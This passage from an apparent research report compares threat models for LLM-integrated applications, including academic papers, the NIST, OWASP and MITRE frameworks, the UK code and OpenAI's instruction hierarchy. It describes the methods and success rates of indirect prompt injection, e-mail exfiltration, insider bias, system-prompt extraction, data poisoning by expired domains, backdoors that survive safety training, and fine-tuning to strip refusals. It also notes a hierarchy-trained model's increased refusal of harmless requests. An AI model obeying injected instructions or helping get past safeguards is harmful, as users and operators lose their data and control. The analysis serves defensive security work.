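To prevent attacks, the owner of a spam filter could retrain the filter, change its threshold or inspect its data, because one organisation controlled all of these. With the mail assistant, control is split among three parties. The software firm can make the application ask for confirmation before it sends anything, but cannot change the model's parameters. The AI developer can train the model to disregard instructions in tool outputs, but does not know which tools the firm will connect. The company can decide only whether to use the product and which mailboxes to open to it. A classification that leaves out these parties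 does not help any of them decide what to do.

### Is control of d just another capability?

A defender of the older taxonomies could reply that they already cover the attacker's role and need only one more entry. "Controls d but not u" is a capability, and it fits in Φ, the set of permitted changes in *Wild Patterns*.

The reply is largely right when the goal is to test a model. A researcher who wants to know whether an assistant follows instructions in e-mail can put such instructions in d and count how often the assistant follows them. The outcome does not depend on who typed the message, so the researcher does not need a real stranger to write it.

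The first difficulty is the boundary between u and d. When a user pastes text from a hostile web page into a request, the attacker's words arrive in u. Both the attacker and the user then control part of u, so a scheme based on the position of the text puts them in the same class, although the user is the attacker's victim. Greshake and colleagues count tricking people into pasting text as a way of delivering an indirect injection, which makes sense only if who wrote the text matters more than where it enters the prompt.

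The same change to d can also be an attack or an ordinary use of the product, depending on who makes it. An employee might mail herself a note that tells the assistant to send her calendar to her boss every Monday. If a stranger sends her a note with the same words, the assistant should not comply. Both people have added the same text to d, so a list of capabilities provides no basis for counting one result as a success and the other as a failure.

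This undermines the ranking of attackers by capability, which let a defender test only the stronger of two attackers with the same aim. The employee ranks above the stranger because she can change u and, by mailing herself, d as well. But different outputs count as harmful for the two of them, and nothing has gone wrong when she has her own calendar sent somewhere. The firm could therefore test the assistant with requests from users like her, find no leaks, and still have an assistant that sends her calendar to anyone who asks by e-mail.

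Defining the entry as "can add text to d and has no right to give instructions" repairs a capability scheme, but the second half of that definition describes a role. Someone still has to record that role, so the objection is only about where to record it.

### Plugins, platforms and users

Within a year of the work on indirect injection, two groups had built threat models that began by identifying the parties involved. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) studied plugins for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service. A plugin connected ChatGPT to an outside company. The travel site Kayak's plugin, for example, let users search for flights in a conversation.

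A plugin worked as follows:

1. The plugin's developer wrote two descriptions of it, one for people and one for the model.
2. When a user enabled the plugin, the platform added the description for the model to the prompt.
3. When the user made a request, the model used the description to decide whether to call the plugin and what data to send.
4. The plugin ran on its developer's own server and returned a response, which the model interpreted and presented to the user.

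The developer's text thus entered the prompt twice, first as a description, before the user had asked for anything, and later as data. In the notation above, a supplier contributed to the standing instructions, next to s, as well as to d, so three inputs do not always have three authors.

Iqbal and colleagues listed what plugins, users and the platform could each do, then asked how each could use those abilities against the others. They grouped the attacks first by the attacker's goal, then by the pair of attacker and victim. They did not assume that any party trusted another. Unfamiliar companies developed the plugins, and the platform could not guarantee what a plugin would do with the data it collected. The scheme still includes capabilities but assigns them to named parties, much as the 2018 trust model of Papernot and colleagues would have allowed.

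The group checked the scheme against 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023. They read each plugin's description and technical specification, and installed those that looked capable of an attack. They found many that could potentially enable attacks listed in the scheme. They cautioned that the causes might be bugs, badly defined interfaces or poor security practice rather than malice, so the findings don't establish that any developer intended an attack.

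Content authors fit less well, because the three main parties do not include someone who writes a hotel review that a travel plugin later returns. Iqbal and colleagues allowed for outsiders by assuming that an external adversary could compromise any of the parties and take over its role. But a hostile reviewer does not need to compromise any of them, since the travel site invites the public to write reviews.

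### Insiders and outsiders in a shopping assistant

*Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the user and the language model's provider are honest and places the threat between them. Its "insider" controls the application and is typically the developer, which this report calls the operator. Its "outsider" corrupts a database that an uncompromised application uses.

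In their model, the application takes the user's query P_U, extracts the relevant details f(P_U), and looks these up in its database to get g(f(P_U)). It combines the query and the information into a prompt:

P_A = α(P_U, g(f(P_U)))

The application processes the model's raw response, R_L, into the answer the user sees, R_A = β(R_L). An outsider can change only what g returns, which corresponds to d. An insider can rewrite the query, choose the system prompt and alter the model's answer before the user sees it. The user never sees P_A, and the model's provider never sees P_U, so neither can tell that the application has changed anything.

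The experiments used a shopping assistant with 50 queries about pairs of products, such as pears and bananas. In the insider's first task, the assistant had to favour one product. People read the answers and counted the following shares as biased in the intended way:

| What the insider changed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 0% |
| The user's query | 62% | 99% |
| The system prompt | 97% | 100% |
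| The answer, by sending it back to the model with a new prompt | 83% | 80% |

When GPT-3.5 did the scoring, it detected bias in 67 per cent of the GPT-4 answers to altered queries, whereas human readers had found it in 99 per cent. Automatic checks may miss subtle recommendations, which would help a dishonest shop.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that insiders are more effective than outsiders, but their tests with toxic content only partly support this. On GPT-3.5, two versions of the outsider's attack succeeded 78 and 84 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent for an insider who changed the system prompt. On GPT-4, one version of the outsider's attack also reached 100 per cent. The structure of the application shows the insider's advantage more clearly than these rates do, because an insider can still change the answer after the model has resisted every instruction in the prompt.

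The proposed defence, Shield, follows from the same structure. It attaches digital signatures to queries and answers so that the user and the model can check where a message came from and whether anyone altered it. Better input labelling by the model would not achieve this, because a dishonest application could supply false labels.

This work still partly mixes role and capability. Its insider category includes a thief who steals the developer's credentials and takes over the application. The thief can do whatever the developer can, but unlike a dishonest developer, one whose credentials were stolen would want to cooperate with the user.

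### How often indirect injection works

By 2026, researchers were reporting the success rates that Greshake and colleagues had left for later. *AlignSentinel* (2026) presents a detector for prompt injection and tests it on three small open models with seven or eight billion parameters. On a public benchmark called OpenPromptInjection, the results before and after the attacker optimised the injected text were:

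| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Attacks missed before | Attacks missed after | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48% | 20% | 0% | 5% | 3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 41% | 17% | 0% | 8% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 19% | 0% | 5% | 9% |

The success rates presumably describe the models without the detector, since a detector that missed nothing would have left no successful attacks. If so, the original attacks worked on the unprotected models nearly half the time. Optimising the attacks to get past the detector helped a little, but made them less than half as likely to work on the models. One plausible reason is that wording which hides an instruction from a detector also makes it less clear to the model.

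These are weak grounds for predicting what would happen to a mail assistant built on a leading commercial model, which is much larger and may have other safeguards. Employees would also probably learn to ignore the detector's warnings if it flagged 15 per cent of the harmless messages in a busy inbox.

*AlignSentinel* also distinguishes between inputs without instructions, inputs whose instructions conflict with the system prompt, and inputs whose instructions agree with it. In one example, the system prompt tells a coding assistant to avoid infinite loops, so an input that asks for code without them agrees with the prompt and an input that permits them conflicts with it. This partly handles the case of a sender who asks the assistant to confirm a meeting time. However, the test is whether the instruction agrees with the operator's wishes, and a stranger could ask for the client's correspondence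 in a way that the system prompt doesn't forbid.

Another defence from 2026, *LocalAlign*, trains a model on difficult examples. Each example starts with a trusted command and untrusted data. A second model writes a malicious command that belongs to the same broad kind of task but calls for a different response, and the researchers insert it into the data. If the trusted command is to summarise a message, the malicious one might be to translate it. These examples are meant to teach the model to judge an instruction by its source when its content looks ordinary.

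Dividing the input into a trusted command and untrusted data is close to what Willison asked for in September 2022. This creates two compartments, but the mail assistant receives text from at least three parties. The software firm's instructions and the employee's request would normally both go into the trusted compartment, where the division does not protect either from the other.

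## How did NIST, OWASP and other frameworks add the missing parties?

The American standards institute NIST published a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in October 2019 and replaced it with finished editions in January 2024 and March 2025. The finished editions adapt the classical scheme to language models mostly by adding attacker capabilities, such as control over documents that a model reads. The definitions of these capabilities mention who usually has them, but neither edition classifies attacks by the attacker's role.

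A framework can treat a party as a possible attacker, a victim, or someone with a duty to prevent harm. In the mail example, the stranger who sends a hostile message is the attacker, the employee is a victim, and the software firm may have a duty to restrict the assistant's sending tool. A framework can give the firm that duty without covering the possibility that the firm itself might misuse the employee's mail.

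### The draft of 2019

The draft *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) reviewed more than a dozen surveys to find the most commonly used terms. Its five main sources included *Wild Patterns* and the 2018 survey by Papernot and colleagues. It also used the 2006, 2010 and 2011 papers that developed the three-axis taxonomy, so it largely summarises the classical literature.

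The taxonomy by Tabassi and colleagues has three dimensions: attacks, defences and consequences. It divides attacks further by target, technique and the attacker's knowledge. A target is a stage of processing, such as a sensor, the digital data or the model. During training, the attacker may read the data, poison it or tamper with the learning algorithm. Once the model is in use, the attacker may evade it or mount an "oracle" attack, which uses the model's answers to learn about the model or its training data.

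None of these categories identifies the attacker. The draft's 104-term glossary defines a threat model by goals, knowledge and capabilities. It also has entries for "trust model", which lists the four classes of party from the 2018 survey, and "outsiders", but the taxonomy uses neither term. The definition of outsiders seems to have narrowed. Papernot and colleagues included adversaries within the enterprise, whereas Tabassi and colleagues refer to "external users or adversaries".

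The taxonomy comes closest to describing a content author in its "indirect poisoning" category, which covers attackers who cannot reach the processed training data and have to corrupt it before processing. A spammer does this by writing messages that a company later converts into word counts for its filter. However, the category would also include an employee who has no access to the training files but can send mail.

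The draft departed from its sources mainly by treating consequences as a separate dimension. The sources had described harm as part of the attacker's intent, but Tabassi and colleagues argued that the outcome also depends on the defences and may differ from what the attacker wanted. This change made some room for the losses of third parties. The draft includes users who lose access to a service and individuals whose medical records an attacker obtains.

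The draft also quotes a risk assessment guide in which NIST tells organisations to look for threats to themselves and threats "directed through organizations against other organizations". The taxonomy has no category for the second kind, which would include an attacker who corrupts a supplier's model to harm the supplier's customers.

NIST accepted comments on its 2019 draft until 30 January 2020 but never issued it in final form. Oprea and Vassilev (2023) replaced it with a new draft on 8 March 2023, the month after Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection.

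### Capabilities in the editions of 2024 and 2025

The finished version is *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024), which shares its main title with the 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues. NIST labels it "E2023", although it came out in January 2024. It classifies attacks along five dimensions:

1. the type of AI system
2. the learning method and the stage at which the attack happens
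3. the attacker's goals
4. the attacker's capabilities
5. the attacker's knowledge

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) kept essentially the same five in the next edition. Both editions separate "predictive" systems, such as spam filters, from "generative" ones, such as language models, and list capabilities for each:

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Predictive, both editions | Generative, 2024 | Generative, 2025 |
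|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or alter training examples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Query access | Submit inputs and see the results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source code control | Alter the learning algorithm's code or its libraries | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model control | Alter the model's parameters | Yes | No | Yes |
| Testing data control | Alter the inputs that a finished model receives | Yes | No | No |
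| Label limit | Work without control over the training labels | Yes | No | No |
| Resource control | Alter documents or web pages that the model reads while in use | No | Yes | Yes |

Resource control is the capability an outside author needs for indirect prompt injection. It resembles testing data control, since in both cases a stranger who writes an e-mail can affect what a model receives. But a filter receives the e-mail as the item to label, whereas an assistant retrieves it while working on somebody's request. Resource control therefore implies a second person whose task the attacker can interfere with.

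Like the older capabilities, resource control is available to people in different roles, such as the author of a web page and a criminal who breaks into its server.

In the notation M(s, u, d), an attacker with query access usually controls the user's request u, and an attacker with resource control can change the outside text d. Control of the training data or the model affects M's parameters. Neither edition has a separate entry for someone who writes the operator's instructions s.

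The two generative lists also differ in how they treat suppliers. In the 2024 edition, source code control includes publishing a malicious model in an open repository such as Hugging Face. The 2025 edition drops source code control from the generative list and puts attackers who offer malicious models under model poisoning, which works through model control. The supplier's position is the same in both editions, but the capability is different, so a company that wanted to know which attacks its model supplier could carry out would have to look in a different place in each.

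### The primary user and the third party

The 2024 edition already mentions the user in its definition of direct prompt injection, which happens when "a user injects text" to change a model's behaviour. Its description of indirect injection refers to outside information the system takes in, even if the user did not supply it directly.

The 2025 edition defines the roles more fully. In a direct attack, the attacker is "the primary user of the system". A third party mounts an indirect attack, which often harms the primary user. These definitions separate the employee who tries to extract the assistant's hidden instructions from the stranger who makes the assistant send the employee's mail elsewhere.

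They also tie each role to a capability. According to the glossary, a direct attack works through query access as opposed to resource control, and an indirect injection works through resource control as opposed to text that the user provides. This leaves two combinations without a clear place:

| Attacker | Hostile text arrives in the user's request | Hostile text arrives in a document the model retrieves |
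|---|---|---|
| The primary user | Direct prompt injection | Unclear: an employee puts instructions in her own file, then asks the assistant to read it |
| A third party | Unclear: an employee pastes text from a hostile website without knowing what it contains | Indirect prompt injection |

The pasted-text case matters in practice because direct and indirect attacks call for different responses. Among the responses to direct attacks, Vassilev and colleagues mention monitoring users and banning those who appear malicious. A software firm that classified attacks only by where the text arrived might ban an employee whom an attacker had tricked into pasting it. Filtering retrieved documents, one of the suggested defences against indirect injection, would miss the pasted text.

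In the other unclear case, the employee might be trying to get around a filter that checks only her typed requests. She is still the attacker, and the firm could reasonably act against her account. If the firm treated the file as an outsider's attack, it would be protecting her from instructions she wrote herself.

The 2025 edition also contains part of a trust model. Its glossary defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by "a higher-trust party such as the application designer". One defence the edition suggests is training models to follow a hierarchy of trust, as Wallace and colleagues had proposed. The application designer, who is the operator in the mail example, is near the top of this hierarchy, as someone whose instructions the model should respect.

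### Harm to users and other people

The definitions of the attacker's goals also changed between 2024 and 2025. For predictive systems, the 2024 edition describes an availability attack as an attempt to break down the model's performance, while the 2025 edition describes it as an attempt to disrupt access for "other users or processes". Under the new wording, the harm falls on people who depend on the system, and the word "other" allows for an attacker who is also a user.

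In 2024, an integrity violation meant incorrect predictions. The 2025 definition covers any deliberate interference that makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives" and serve the attacker's purposes instead. This fits an assistant better, because an assistant can send a message to the wrong person without labelling anything. It also raises the question of whose intentions count. If the software firm designs the assistant to send the firm copies of employees' correspondence, the assistant achieves the firm's objectives and misperforms only from the employees' point of view.

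The 2025 edition covers the stranger's e-mail about Thursday's meeting fairly well. In its terms, the stranger uses resource control to carry out an indirect prompt injection that results in a privacy compromise. It lists an almost identical technique, in which an attacker makes a model in an e-mail client forward messages to the attacker's inbox. Its privacy category, unlike the one from 2011, includes private data that the model can reach through connected resources.

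The 2019 draft covers the consequence of this attack, but none of its techniques describes the attack itself. The draft counts obtaining personal information about an individual as a privacy violation, whether or not the information was in the training data. Among its techniques, evasion causes wrong labels, and an oracle attack requires the attacker to submit inputs and observe the answers, which the stranger does not need to do.

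The client whose correspondence leaks is harder to place in the 2025 edition. Vassilev and colleagues describe privacy attacks through indirect injection as affecting the system or its primary users, and the client is neither. The 2019 wording, "one or more individual", would have covered the client. Some of the 2025 examples do include people outside the system. In one, a hostile e-mail makes a model target everyone in the user's contact list with similar messages.

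### From abuse to misuse

Both editions list a fourth goal for generative systems besides availability, integrity and privacy. The 2024 edition calls it abuse, which occurs when an attacker "repurposes a GenAI system's intended use" to achieve their own objectives. Its examples include hate speech, media that incites violence, and malicious code. The victims of such abuse need not have any contact with the system.

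The 2025 edition replaces "abuse" with "misuse enablement", in which an attacker circumvents technical restrictions the owner has placed on the system's use. Vassilev and colleagues explain that different models have different restrictions, but attackers often get around them in similar ways, so a taxonomy can classify the techniques without specifying which uses are harmful.

Under the new definition, misuse enablement covers harm to outsiders only if the system's owner prohibits the use that causes it. Suppose two companies run identical chatbots, and a user gets each chatbot to write a fraudulent letter. If one company prohibits this and the other permits it, only the first incident counts as misuse enablement, although the recipients are equally deceived.

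The narrower definition may also explain why the 2025 section on indirect prompt injection has headings only for availability, integrity and privacy violations, while the 2024 section also had one for abuse violations. If a hostile web page makes a chatbot recommend a fraudulent product, the 2025 edition classes this as an integrity attack that makes the chatbot act against its own user.

An operator can be an attacker under the 2025 definition of misuse, though the edition does not use the term "operator". Model control includes the ability to change a model through a public fine-tuning service, where customers give the AI developer more training examples. An attacker can use such a service to remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. These services are meant for developers who adapt a model to their own applications, so the attacker could be one of them. Such an operator violates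 the AI developer's restrictions. The definition does not cover an operator who leaves the restrictions in place and works against the application's users.

### Suppliers of models and data

Suppliers have a clearer place in NIST's editions than operators do. Both editions say that "suppliers of model technology" may add malicious code to a model, and both link backdoors to outsourced training, which Gu and colleagues studied in 2017. Each edition also has a section on supply chain attacks against generative systems.

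In the 2024 edition, that section begins with malicious code in model files, a danger that has little to do with learning. Developers often download models in formats such as Python's pickle, and loading such a file can run any code hidden in it. Vassilev and colleagues recommended scanning model files for vulnerabilities and using safer formats. The 2025 edition has no separate heading for this problem. It discusses only supply chain attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leaves the rest to ordinary software security.

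This boundary makes sense for a taxonomy of machine learning attacks, but it splits one party's conduct between two fields. A dishonest supplier could hide malicious code in the file or train a backdoor into the model, and a customer deciding whether to trust the supplier would need to consider both.

The 2025 edition treats the second danger as serious because customers may be unable to detect it. Researchers have found backdoors that survive both further training by the customer and safety training. Programmers can often inspect open-source software for hidden functions, but they may have no comparable way to inspect a model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest treating the model as untrusted and designing the application to limit the damage from hostile outputs. For the mail assistant, this could mean requiring the employee's approval before any message leaves the company,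 whatever the AI developer promises about its model.

The supply of training data involves more parties than the supply of models. The publisher of a large dataset may provide only a list of web addresses, from which an AI developer downloads the contents. An attack can then proceed as follows:

1. The publisher lists a page whose owner later lets the domain name expire.
2. The attacker buys the domain and replaces the page with new text or images.
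3. An AI developer downloads the dataset and receives the attacker's version.
4. The developer trains a model on it.

The 2024 edition cites research in which poisoning 0.001 per cent of a web-scale dataset caused targeted failures. As a defence, the publisher can list a cryptographic hash for each item, and the developer can check each download against its hash. Vassilev and colleagues caution that this may not scale well to some large datasets.

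The attacker in this example writes web content and has no dealings with the publisher or the developer. The publisher is a supplier and may have acted honestly throughout. The term "supply chain attack" covers both dishonest suppliers and outsiders who exploit honest ones, much as "poisoning" did in the older taxonomies.

The 2025 edition discusses tools that let artists alter their pictures to damage models trained on them. The tools' creators wanted to help artists protect their copyright, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that malicious people could also use them. An artist who publishes such a picture has training data control if an AI developer collects it. The developer would call this poisoning, while the artist may regard the collection as the original wrong. Like the residents who misled Waze, the artist is the attacker only if the analysis starts from the system owner's point of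 view.

The 2025 edition opens with an index that gives each attack an identifying number. Four of its five main headings are attacker goals: availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. The fifth, "Supply Chain Attacks", describes how the attacker gets in. Its only entry is model poisoning, which the index also lists as a way to violate availability and integrity. The extra heading makes supply chain attacks easier to find, but it means the index classifies attacks partly by goal and partly by means of entry.

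### Agents and operators in the 2025 edition

An agent is a system that repeatedly prompts a model, carries out the actions the model specifies, and returns the results to it. The mail assistant is a simple example. The 2025 edition has a separate two-paragraph section on agents, which concludes that they are vulnerable to the direct and indirect attacks already described and that an attacker can also make them run code or send out data. Vassilev and colleagues note that security research on agents is still at an early stage.

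The section adds no new capabilities or parties. This is reasonable for a mail assistant with one user, because the attack by e-mail is the same whether the assistant takes one step or twenty, but less so when several agents from different companies exchange messages. The employee's assistant might receive a hostile instruction from a supplier's scheduling agent, which took it from a web page. Resource control describes what the page's author can do to the scheduling agent, but the employee's company would also want to know whether the supplier was an attacker, another victim, or a careless intermediary.

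Operators appear in the 2025 edition mainly as the people who should prevent attacks. NIST addresses both finished editions to those who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems, whereas the 2019 draft was mainly for machine learning researchers and practitioners. In the 2025 edition, NIST tells application designers to assume that prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted sources. It suggests using several models with different permissions, or letting a model access untrusted data only through a well-defined interface.

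These are suggestions, since NIST's guidance is voluntary. They show who could act, but they create no obligation to the employee or her company.

Operators can also be victims. For some combinations of models and data, researchers extracted more than 60 per cent of hidden prompts using a small set of fixed queries, such as a request to repeat the whole conversation. Vassilev and colleagues note that companies may regard these prompts as commercial secrets. A user might also manipulate an agent's tools to run commands on the operator's database.

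The previous section compared three ways in which confidential text could leave the mail assistant. The 2025 edition covers the first two:

| Case | Classification in the 2025 edition | Position of the software firm |
|---|---|---|
| The employee extracts the hidden instructions | Direct prompting attack through query access; privacy compromise | Victim |
| A stranger's e-mail makes the assistant send a client's correspondence | Indirect prompt injection through resource control; privacy compromise | Possible defender |
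| The firm instructs the assistant to copy the correspondence to itself | No clear match | Attacker |

One could stretch the privacy category to include the third case, because the firm obtains information it has no right to see. The method is harder to fit, because the firm writes the instructions that the other definitions treat as legitimate. It does not need to poison the training data, alter the model, plant a document or submit a deceptive query.

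### OWASP's lists and MITRE's matrix

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, released its first Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2023. The first entry is prompt injection, which includes hostile instructions from users and instructions that outsiders place in websites or files. The fifth covers the supply chain, including third-party datasets, pre-trained models and plugins.

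OWASP's entry on "excessive agency" describes a personal assistant that reads its user's mail through a plugin. The assistant only needs to summarise messages, but the developer has chosen a plugin that can also send them. A stranger can then send an e-mail that makes the assistant send spam from the user's account. OWASP suggests using a plugin that can't send mail, granting read-only permission, or requiring the user to approve each message before it is sent. The example distinguishes the attacker, the victim and the developer who could have prevented the attack. But OWASP organises its list by type of vulnerability, so readers have to find the parties within each entry.

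The 2025 edition, released in November 2024, moved the supply chain up to third place and extended the poisoning entry from training data to models. It also notes that indirect injection can be unintentional. In its example, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to detect applications written with AI. An applicant unaware of the instruction uses a language model to improve a résumé and triggers it. The company is a content author whose text affects someone else's assistant, but it did not intend to attack the applicant.

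In December 2025, OWASP added a separate Top 10 for agentic applications. The list includes the hijacking of an agent's goals, supply chain weaknesses and insecure communication between agents. The last of these covers text that comes directly from another machine, a case that NIST's short section on agents does not discuss.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, started instead from the stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance and initial access. With Microsoft and other companies, it published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which lists techniques for each stage, in October 2020 and renamed it ATLAS in 2021. The first version already covered backdoored pre-trained models, and MITRE added direct and indirect prompt injection in 2023.

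ATLAS also includes case studies that record the actor and the target of each incident, so a security team can see that a researcher used a technique in one case and a criminal used it in another. As in the classical taxonomies, anyone with the necessary access can use the techniques.

### Duties in the British code

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The code differs from the other frameworks in that it begins with the parties. It names five groups of stakeholders:

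| Group in the code | Meaning | Nearest party in the mail example |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Those who create or adapt a model or system | The AI developer, and the software firm where it adapts the model |
| System operators | Those responsible for deploying a system | The software firm |
| Data custodians | Those who control permissions for data and look after its integrity | The company, for its employees' mail |
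| End-users | Those who use the system | The employee |
| Affected entities | People and technologies that the system affects indirectly | The client whose correspondence the assistant can read |

The code sets out 13 principles, and its detailed provisions specify which groups have to carry them out. For instance, developers and system operators share responsibility for assessing threats and securing the supply chain, while system operators have to keep logs of what the system and its users do. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a technical specification based on the code in April 2025.

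The code includes the client among its affected entities, whereas NIST's account of privacy attacks gives him no position. But the code treats him as someone to be protected and does not cover the possibility that he might also send the hostile e-mail. Its introduction mentions indirect prompt injection as a risk, but the code has no separate group for people who write outside text. This omission is understandable because a code of practice can place duties on a software firm but has little influence over a stranger who wants to break into a mailbox.

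The code is the most explicit of these frameworks about what operators have to do, but its duties are written for operators who want the system to be secure. If the software firm is copying employees' mail, requiring the firm to keep its own logs will not protect those employees unless somebody else can inspect the logs.

The table below gives each party's position and the edition in which it first appears. The NIST editions are the 2019 draft and the two finished versions.

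| Framework | Content author | Supplier | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Glossary entry for outsiders, 2019; attacker through resource control, 2024; attacker as a "third party", 2025 | Glossary mention of system providers, 2019; attacker, 2024 | Defender and victim, 2025; not named as an attacker on users |
| OWASP, language model applications | Attacker, 2023; unintentional source of an injection, 2025 edition | Source of vulnerabilities, 2023 | Defender, 2023 |
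| OWASP, agentic applications | Attacker who hijacks an agent's goals, December 2025 | Source of vulnerabilities, December 2025 | Defender, December 2025 |
| MITRE | Attacker through indirect prompt injection, 2023 | Source of a backdoored model, 2020 | Usually the target, 2020 |
| British code and ETSI specification | No separate group; indirect prompt injection mentioned as a risk, January 2025 | Bearer of duties as a developer or data custodian, January 2025 | Bearer of duties as a system operator, January 2025 |

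## When did the operator come to be treated as a possible attacker?

Researchers began to treat the operator as a possible attacker in 2023. That year, Jiang and colleagues studied a developer who secretly biases a shopping assistant, and Iqbal and colleagues examined what the makers of ChatGPT plugins could do to users. A large experiment with human participants followed in 2025. AI developers have published rules for operators since 2024, but these rules describe operators mainly as customers whose instructions a model should follow within limits.

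### Guidance written for operators

The operator is harder to add to a security framework than the content author or the supplier, because the operator is usually the framework's reader. A software firm that wants to copy employees' mail will ignore advice on securing its assistant. Guidance on stopping such a firm has to address others, such as the AI developer, the store that lists the assistant, or the company that buys it.

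It is also hard to tell an operator's attack from ordinary use. An order in a stranger's e-mail is suspicious in itself because strangers have no right to give the mail assistant orders, but the firm does have that right, and customers pay for a model that obeys it. The same instruction to ask every user's age can come from a wine shop that might need it for a legal check or from an operator building profiles to sell.

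Operators can attack three different victims:

| What the operator does | Example | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the application against its users | The firm makes the mail assistant coax private details out of employees | The employees |
| Uses the model to harm outsiders | The firm sells a service that writes fraudulent letters | The people who receive the letters |
| Attacks the AI developer | The firm collects a model's answers to train a copy of it | The AI developer |

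An operator's attack on the AI developer fits the classical scheme well, because the developer owns the model and has reason to defend it. Harm to outsiders resembles the misuse categories in the newer frameworks, and the application's users may be accomplices. An attack on users fits worst, because the operator, who would normally defend the application, is the attacker. These cases can overlap, since an operator who gets around a model's safeguards to deceive users also breaks the AI developer's rules.

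### The operator at the top of the instruction hierarchy

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy that gave the highest privilege to the system message, which the operator writes. User messages came next, followed by the model's own outputs and then tool outputs. They described attacks by users on applications, for instance to get past the operator's restrictions, and attacks by third parties on users, for instance to steal their data. They did not describe attacks by operators on users.

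Their training method sorts lower-ranked instructions by whether they agree with higher-ranked ones:

1. For instructions that agree, a model splits a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts. The researchers place the parts at different levels and train the model to give the answer it would give to the whole request.
2. For instructions that conflict, they train the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it cannot proceed.

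They applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo and reported that its defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63 per cent. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, rose by more than 30 per cent, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. However, the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests in two tests where those requests were written to resemble attacks.

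In one training example, the system message sets up "HobbyHelper", a chatbot that helps people find hobbies. The user then tells it to insist that people buy rare, expensive equipment from a particular retailer, described as the chatbot's partner, before they start any hobby. The correct answer in the training data is a refusal. If the operator had put the same demand in the system message, it would have had the highest privilege, and this part of the training would have favoured compliance, even though obeying it would cost people looking for a hobby just as much.

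The jailbreak tests come closer to treating the operator as an attacker, because Wallace and colleagues put the jailbreaks in the system message. The dangerous requests, such as how to make a bomb, involve harm to third parties. The researchers evidently did not want a model to obey everything in a system message, but the tests do not measure whether the model would help an operator deceive a user.

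In any such hierarchy, only a rule ranked above the operator's instructions can protect a user from the operator. Users' own messages rank below those instructions, so the rule has to come from the AI developer. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to five levels, after finding no published training recipe with more than three or four. It treats violations near the top as inherently more serious than violations near the bottom, which is a sensible way to protect the platform's safety rules from tool outputs. But an operator who exploits a user violates nothing in the hierarchy unless a rule above the operator forbids it.

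### What OpenAI allows operators to do

OpenAI began publishing such rules in May 2024 with a first draft of its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists the first objective as "assist the developer and end user", which groups their interests together. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the draft ranked the platform's rules first, then the developer (the operator), then the user, then tools.

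In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) described platform-level rules as ones that neither developers nor users could override. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in September 2025 the company renamed this level "root" and placed it above "system", which had previously had the same authority. "System" had also changed meaning since the work of Wallace and colleagues, in which the application developer wrote the system message. In the newer scheme, only OpenAI can write system messages, and the operator writes developer messages.

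OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of 27 October, sets out these levels:

| Level | Who sets the instructions | Can the operator override them? |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Model Spec and its detailed policies | No |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in system messages | No |
| Developer | The operator, with some defaults from OpenAI | Yes |
| User | The end user, with some defaults from OpenAI | Yes |
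| Guideline | OpenAI | Yes, even by implication |
| No authority | Tools, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages | They count only if a higher instruction gives them authority |

An operator can therefore remove any protection that OpenAI has placed at the developer, user or guideline level, but cannot remove root or system rules. Most root rules prohibit contributing to catastrophic risks, causing people direct physical harm, breaking the law, or undermining the order of authority. OpenAI also commits, for all uses of its models, to safeguarding people's privacy in their interactions with AI and to preventing targeted or large-scale manipulation.

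A section added in October 2025 discourages language or behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they see it as a companion. Some operators have a conflict of interest, because a company that sells an AI companion might earn more from users who depend on it. The section is at root level, so the company cannot switch it off with a developer message.

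OpenAI relies partly on competition to protect users from rules that are merely annoying. It gives developers broad latitude and expects those who restrict their users too much to lose business. This works only if users notice what the operator has done. OpenAI also acknowledges that users may not know that developer messages exist, and that their goals may differ from the developer's. In an application built on OpenAI's programming interface, the model cannot tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer. The person typing might be an employee, or a programmer at the software firm testing a new prompt.

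OpenAI makes further promises about its own products, such as ChatGPT. People should be able to learn the important rules behind a model's behaviour, and customisation should not override any principle above the guideline level. Subject to its usage policies, OpenAI encourages outside developers to do the same but does not require it, because it may not make sense in every case. OpenAI argues that users can always turn to ChatGPT for a more transparent service, but an employee whose company has chosen a particular mail assistant may not have that option at work.

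With ChatGPT, OpenAI is both the supplier and the operator, so no outside party ranks above it in the hierarchy. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI promised never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in products it operates itself. It also committed to optimising responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Users depend on the company to keep these promises.

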